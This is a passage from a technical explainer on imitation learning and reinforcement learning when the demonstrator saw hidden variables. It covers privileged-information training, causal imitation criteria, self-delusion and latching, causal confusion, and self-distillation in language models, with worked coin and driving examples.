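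The statistical tests on Hopper, described in an earlier section, are good evidence that each hidden number acts as a confounder. The relationships they found were much stronger than those found when random noise replaced the hidden number. But neither test compares a number's value at one step with its value at the next, so they don't show whether it is fresh. They also don't measure how far the confounding shifts the estimated values, and a test on a large dataset can detect a relationship too weak to matter. The tests cover only Hopper, while ten of the 18 environments use other robots.

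The experiments therefore show that a potential inspired by the causal bound often helps when sensors are missing. They are weaker evidence that it helps because it is a valid bound under confounding. A test in which the simulator redraws a hidden variable, such as a gust of wind, at each step would fit the theorem better.

### Training with sensors the robot will not have

Engineers who control a simulator can also train with its exact values for every contact force and object position, and still produce a policy that works without this *privileged information*. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes two common ways to do this.

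In an *asymmetric actor-critic*, an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates returns. The critic receives the full simulator state, while the actor receives only the observations the real robot will have. This does not reintroduce confounding, because the actor chooses actions from its observations. Engineers discard the critic after training. *PIGDreamer* (2025) extends the idea to agents that learn a model of their environment. It trains one model on partial observations and another on privileged information, uses the second to improve the first, and switches off the privileged parts at deployment.

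The other approach trains a teacher with privileged information and then a student that imitates it from the robot's own sensors. In *PTLD* (2026), which studies touch-based robotic hands, the teacher receives the state of the object and its contacts, while the student receives a history of sensor readings. The student acts during its own training, and the teacher provides the targets for the situations it reaches. The student therefore learns from histories that contain its own actions rather than the teacher's, like those it will encounter after training.

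In the coin example, the teacher sees the coin and always matches it. If one toss settles all ten rounds, the student can learn to guess in the first round and infer the coin from the reward, so its expected total reward is 9.5, against the teacher's 10. If the coin is tossed again each round, the student can only guess, and its expected total is 5. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* makes the same point more generally: if the history does not reveal what the teacher knew, exact imitation may be impossible, and the student needs a robust response of its own or another sensor.

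*Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025) compares these approaches on a simulated hand that turns a screwdriver. The policy with privileged information in both actor and critic did best. Performance dropped noticeably when the actor lost this information, and dropped further when the critic lost it too. Longer training did not close the gap. But a policy that received a history of the hand's joint readings came close to the best one, so for this task that history contained most of what the missing sensors would have measured.

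All of these methods need a simulator, or at least a teacher who can respond to the situations the student gets into. An offline dataset provides neither. A hospital record doesn't show what the doctors would have done for a patient whom the student had treated differently, and the student has to learn from histories in which the doctors chose every action.

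## What goes wrong when an agent copies a demonstrator who saw more?

*Imitation learning* trains an agent to act as a demonstrator did, often because the dataset contains no rewards. The simplest method, *behavioural cloning*, fits a model that predicts the demonstrator's action from what the imitator can observe. The imitator then acts on those predictions.

In the coin example, an imitator that cannot see the coin can match the demonstrator's action frequencies perfectly and still earn 0.5 per round instead of 0.9, because it follows the averaged behaviour policy, which does not depend on the coin. More demonstrations would not help, because the frequencies already match.

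### When copying succeeds

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows when an imitator is guaranteed to match the demonstrator's reward. The imitator knows the causal diagram but not the functions behind it, and the data doesn't include the rewards.

Their condition, the *π-backdoor criterion*, concerns a set Z of variables that the imitator observes before it acts. The condition holds if Z blocks every path between the action X and the reward Y that remains after removing the arrows that leave X. A variable in Z blocks any path that runs through it, unless two arrowheads on the path meet at that variable. In that case, the variable blocks the path when it is left out of Z and opens the path when it is included.

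If the condition holds, the imitator should copy the frequencies P(x|z). Its rewards then have the distribution

P(y|do(π)) = Σ P(z) × P(x|z) × P(y|z,do(x))

with the sum over all values of z and x. Because Z blocks the back-door paths, P(y|z,do(x)) equals P(y|z,x). The sum is then just P(y), the demonstrator's own distribution. The imitator never needs to know P(y|z,x), so it can do without recorded rewards.

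Zhang and colleagues also prove that if no such set exists, no policy computed from the data matches the demonstrator's reward in every environment with that diagram, though one may match it in some. In the hockey example, the condition fails because the player's health affects both the decision to shoot and the result, yet always shooting earns the same reward as the player does.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives two examples that differ in a single camera. Three variables describe the cars in front of, behind and to the side of a driver, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Car horns sound if an odd number of the variables are 1. The driver brakes if the horns sound, and this policy always earns a reward of 1. The imitating car has no microphone.

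| Path with the arrow from braking to reward erased | Three cameras | No side camera |
|---|---|---|
| Braking ← horns ← car in front → reward | blocked | blocked |
| Braking ← horns ← car behind → reward | blocked | blocked |
| Braking ← horns ← car at the side → reward | blocked | open |
| Imitator's average reward | 1 | 0.5 |

With three cameras, copying succeeds even though the imitator never observes the direct cause of the driver's action, so the criterion is weaker than action sufficiency. Without the side camera, the other two cameras carry no information about whether the number is odd, so every policy earns 0.5.

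An imitator can also fail by using too many variables. Suppose a driver brakes whenever the tail light of the car ahead is on, which happens half the time. The road is icy half the time, independently of the light. The driver earns 1 for braking on a dry road or for not braking on an icy one, and so averages 0.5. A car on the left brakes only when the light is on and the road is icy. The imitator sees that car but neither the light nor the ice.

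An imitator that ignores the car on the left and brakes half the time also earns 0.5, but one that copies the driver's frequencies separately for each behaviour of that car earns only 1/3. When the car on the left brakes, this second imitator always brakes and earns nothing. In the remaining cases, the driver braked a third of the time but never on ice, and so earned a reward of 1 in two thirds of them. The imitator brakes equally often but regardless of the ice, so it earns that reward in only 4/9 of them. Two arrowheads meet at the car on the left, so conditioning on it opens the path from braking through the light and the ice to the reward.

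Zhang and colleagues tested a diagram of this kind on modified recordings of highway traffic. They measured how far each imitator's reward distribution was from the demonstrator's as a sum of differences in probability. The distance was 0.0018 for the imitator that left out the neighbouring car and 0.2937 for the one that used everything it could see.

Sometimes an imitator can match the demonstrator's reward only by choosing actions at different frequencies than the demonstrator did. In another of their examples, a front-door variable lies between action and reward, and the dataset includes the rewards. The demonstrator plays 0 in 82% of rounds and earns 0.82 on average. An imitator that copied these frequencies would earn about 0.70, but the front-door formula shows that always playing 0 would earn 0.82.

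### Several actions in a row

For longer tasks, Kumor and colleagues check the actions from last to first. They replace the demonstrator's last action with the imitator's policy, then examine the action before it in the changed diagram. An action passes if it meets the one-step condition or if it no longer influences the reward once the later actions follow the imitator's policies. They prove that the imitator can be sure of matching the demonstrator if and only if every action passes.

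For example, suppose the demonstrator sees the coin, plays the side it shows, and then plays the same action again. Only the second action earns a reward. The imitator sees the coin between the two actions, so its first action is a guess. In the demonstrations, the second action always matches both the first action and the coin. An imitator that learns to repeat its first action earns 0.5 on average, while one that learns to follow the coin earns 1. Both rules fit the data perfectly, so the imitator needs the diagram to choose between them.

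Kumor and colleagues drew 10,000 random environments for each of several diagrams. In a diagram like this one, the average gap between demonstrator and imitator was 0.04% when the imitator followed their criterion and 0.26% when it used everything it could see. Both gaps are small because the hidden variable is not decisive in most random environments. The fall from 1 to 0.5 happens in environments built to make it decisive.

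### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

The imitator that repeats its first guess treats that guess as if it came from someone who had seen the coin. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error *self-delusion*. It can affect any model that learns to predict a demonstrator's next action from the actions so far and then generates actions itself.

Suppose one toss settles the whole run, nobody shows the imitator any rewards, and the demonstrator matches the coin 90% of the time in each round. If the demonstrator's first action is 1, the coin shows 1 with probability 0.9, and the next action is 1 with probability

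P(x₂=1|x₁=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

This is a correct prediction about the demonstrator. Now the model acts by itself. It has no information about the coin, so it picks its first action at random. If that happens to be 1, the same formula makes it play 1 again with probability 0.82, and after two 1s with probability 0.89. But a random pick says nothing about the coin. With the action treated as an intervention, the belief stays at 0.5 and so does the probability of repeating it:

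P(x₂=1|do(x₁=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Without feedback, the delusion does not lower the average reward, because every policy that cannot see the coin earns 0.5. The delusion does harm when feedback could have corrected the imitator. Suppose the imitator sees after each round whether it won, and that it wins 80% of the time when its action matches the coin and 20% of the time when it doesn't. The imitator plays 1 and loses.

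| | Own action counted as evidence | Own action as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for coin = 1 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Weight for coin = 0 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Belief that the coin shows 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Probability of playing 1 again | 0.65 | 0.26 |

The loss should have made the imitator switch, but the false evidence from its own action outweighs it.

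Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a five-armed bandit. The demonstrator plays the best arm 60% of the time, and that arm gives a reward 75% of the time, against 25% for the others. They show three runs of 20 rounds for each kind of imitator. The imitator that counts its own actions as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs. In one, it played the same arm 19 times while collecting only five rewards. The imitator that treats its actions as interventions mostly played the best arm by the end of all three runs. The argument does not depend on these six short runs, which only illustrate it.

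### The remedy and its conditions

With a full model of the task, the correction is simple: leave the probability of the imitator's own action out of the belief update, as in the right-hand column of the table. A network trained on demonstrations has no such model, because it predicts the next action directly from the past. Ortega and colleagues therefore change the training, in a scheme they call *counterfactual teaching*:

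1. The imitator predicts the demonstrator's next action.
2. It picks its own action from that prediction, and this action goes into its memory.
3. The demonstrator, who knows U, reveals what they would have done at this point.
4. Training raises the probability that the imitator gave to the demonstrator's answer.

The imitator's histories then contain its own uninformed actions, so it learns that these actions provide no evidence about U. The method needs a demonstrator who sees U during training and can respond to whatever the imitator does, like the privileged teachers of robotic hands in the previous section. It also needs a network flexible enough to learn the correct probabilities.

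A fixed dataset does not meet these conditions, because a record no longer applies once the imitator departs from it. Ortega and colleagues leave this case as an open problem. Switching to another record that begins with the imitator's action does not work either, because the hidden variable may have had a different value there. Even a dataset with every possible sequence would have this problem. The problem disappears if no hidden variable influences the demonstrator, and it hardly matters if the observations quickly reveal the hidden variable.

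### Why interaction helps

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested the same error on a larger scale in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. In their version of the five-armed bandit, the imitator sees noisy feedback on whether it picked the correct arm, and it can use its whole history. They compared two imitators that used identical formulas, except that one counted its own actions as evidence. They ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps for each combination of demonstrator error rate and feedback error rate.

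The imitator that treated its actions as interventions matched the demonstrator wherever the feedback was at all informative. The imitator that did not matched the demonstrator in some settings but failed in neighbouring ones, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it could pick an arm at random and repeat it indefinitely, which Swamy and colleagues call *latching*. An arm picked this way is the right one only one time in five.

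The two-action coin example suggests why the boundary is sharp. Let p be the demonstrator's accuracy and q the accuracy of the feedback, both above one half. Once the imitator assigns a high probability to the wrong side, its own actions strengthen that belief by an average of (2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p)) in log-odds per round, while the feedback weakens it by an average of (2q − 1) × ln(q/(1 − q)). The wrong belief can therefore last forever if p is greater than q, but not if p is less than q. With 80% accurate feedback, an imitator of a 90% accurate demonstrator can stay wrong forever, while an imitator of a 70% accurate demonstrator eventually recovers. Swamy and colleagues likewise found that cloning worked over a wider range of feedback when the demonstrator made more mistakes.

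They also trained neural networks to control two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each robot had to run at a target speed that changed between episodes and that only the demonstrator saw from the start. The HalfCheetah imitator saw whether it was above or below the target, while the Ant imitator found out the target after 200 steps. Swamy and colleagues compared behavioural cloning with DAgger, an algorithm in which the imitator acts and the demonstrator labels the situations it reaches with the actions it would take. They tested each method with only the current step as input and with the last five steps.

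History made the cloned policies worse on both robots. It did not cause a sharp drop for DAgger, and DAgger with history eventually predicted the demonstrator's actions better than DAgger without it. These results are averages over only four runs, and they are weaker evidence of self-delusion than the bandit because history can hurt cloning for another reason, described in the section on causal confusion below.

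When an imitator interacts with the environment and trains on its own histories, its average shortfall over a very long episode depends only on the errors that remain after it has seen a long history, multiplied by the reward lost in recovering from a mistake. The bound for cloning adds up the errors from every step, including the early ones that the imitator could not avoid. Swamy and colleagues construct problems in which cloning does as badly as this bound allows.

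The guarantee requires that the history eventually reveals the context and that early mistakes are not fatal, so it does not apply when the context is a coin that the environment tosses again each round. An imitator can also learn from interaction without the demonstrator, by practising in the environment and comparing its runs with the demonstrations, as some methods that infer a reward function do.

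In Swamy and colleagues' setting, the demonstrator saw the hidden variable. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) also consider noise that neither the demonstrator nor the imitator saw, and correct for it by using earlier parts of each run as instruments. They report better results on simulated robots than earlier causal methods.

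### Tests on language models

Language models now learn from better-informed teachers too. In on-policy self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher. The student sees only a maths problem, while the teacher also sees its solution. The student writes an attempt, and training moves the student's probability for each next word towards the teacher's. This setup avoids self-delusion because the student learns from its own attempts, but the student still averages over the solutions it can't see.

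*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that the best student that sees less than its teacher reproduces the teacher's probabilities averaged over everything the teacher might have seen. The remaining error equals the information that the teacher's choice carries about what the student cannot see. For a blind student of the coin demonstrator, this error is 0.53 bits per round, and more training cannot remove it.

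They measured how much seeing the solution helped by cutting attempts short and letting the model continue them, either with the solution (as the teacher) or without it (as the student). With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the teacher reached the correct answer in 77% of attempts that had originally failed, and the student in 37%. For attempts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. They then trained only on attempts with correct final answers, where the teacher's advantage is small, and showed the teacher another of the student's attempts instead of the solution. This improved scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points at three model sizes, while the gain from the usual method fell from 3.05 points for the smallest model to 0.14 for the largest.

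Averaging is probably not the main reason for that difference. As model size increased from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, the teacher's advantage on failed attempts fell from 40 points to 17, but the new method's benefit over the usual one grew from 0.59 points to 1.86. The new method also gives the student more practice in finishing, since most attempts in the usual method ran out of space before they reached an answer.

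The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that the same privileged information can harm models trained to reason at length but help models trained to follow instructions.

Six small language models that call software tools showed behaviour that looks like latching in *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026). After a call had failed and the error message was in the transcript, the probability of choosing the same call again from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan attributes 83% of the effect to the presence of the call's text, whatever the message said about it. Replacing the text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect, which suggests that the models were mostly copying a string. Self-delusion would also make a call more likely merely because it is in the transcript. The experiment does not vary what the people behind the training data knew, so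 it cannot show how much self-delusion contributes.

### Causal confusion

An imitator can also go wrong because it sees a variable that the demonstrator did not use. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera shows the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on these images may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's actions well, because a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next. On the road, the network never starts to brake, because the light stays off until it does. A network that cannot see the dashboard must rely on the view of the road, and it drives well.

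De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in several simulated tasks. Imitators given this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or failed completely. The researchers also cite another team's results from a realistic driving game, where some imitators saw the car's past positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
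| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The imitator with history predicted the demonstrations better and drove worse, so testing on more demonstrations would not have revealed the problem.

Causal confusion and self-delusion can both make an imitator repeat its last action, but they have different causes. In causal confusion, the imitator sees everything the demonstrator used, so it could execute the demonstrator's policy, but it has learned a different rule that also fits the data. In self-delusion, the demonstrator's past actions are evidence about something hidden from the imitator. The imitator's only mistake is to treat its own past actions as evidence too.

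The remedies also differ. For causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of the visible variables. They then find the right subset by trying the resulting policies in the environment or by asking the demonstrator about situations where the policies choose different actions. Ignoring the brake light solves the imitator's problem. When the coin is hidden, however, the imitator cannot ignore its past actions, because it must remember what it played to infer the coin's side from a loss.

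This difference also affects whether purely offline remedies can work. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats the previous action as the misleading variable and corrects for it without any interaction during training. Swamy and colleagues object that such methods can't have strong guarantees, because only interaction reliably prevents latching. Their objection is convincing when the demonstrator knew something that the imitator has to infer from its own experience, but weaker when the current observation already contains everything the demonstrator used.
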